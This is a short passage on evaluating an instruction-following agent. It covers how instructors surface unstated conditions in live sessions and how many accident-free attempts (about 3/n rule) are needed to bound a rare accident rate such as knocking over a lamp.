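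Conditions that instructors leave unsaid are the hardest to test cheaply, because only the instructors can reveal the ones researchers didn't anticipate. The few hundred live sessions suggested earlier, with private notes written in advance, are therefore worth their cost. Once instructors identify a condition, researchers can add it to replayed scenarios and check it in every later version of the agent.

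Measuring the rate of rare accidents takes a large sample. If an agent makes $n$ independent attempts without knocking over a lamp, the 95% upper limit on its accident rate is about $3/n$, so 100 accident-free attempts are still compatible with a rate of 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 accident-free attempts, or roughly seven hours of live evaluation. Every attempt has to give the agent a real chance of hitting the lamp.
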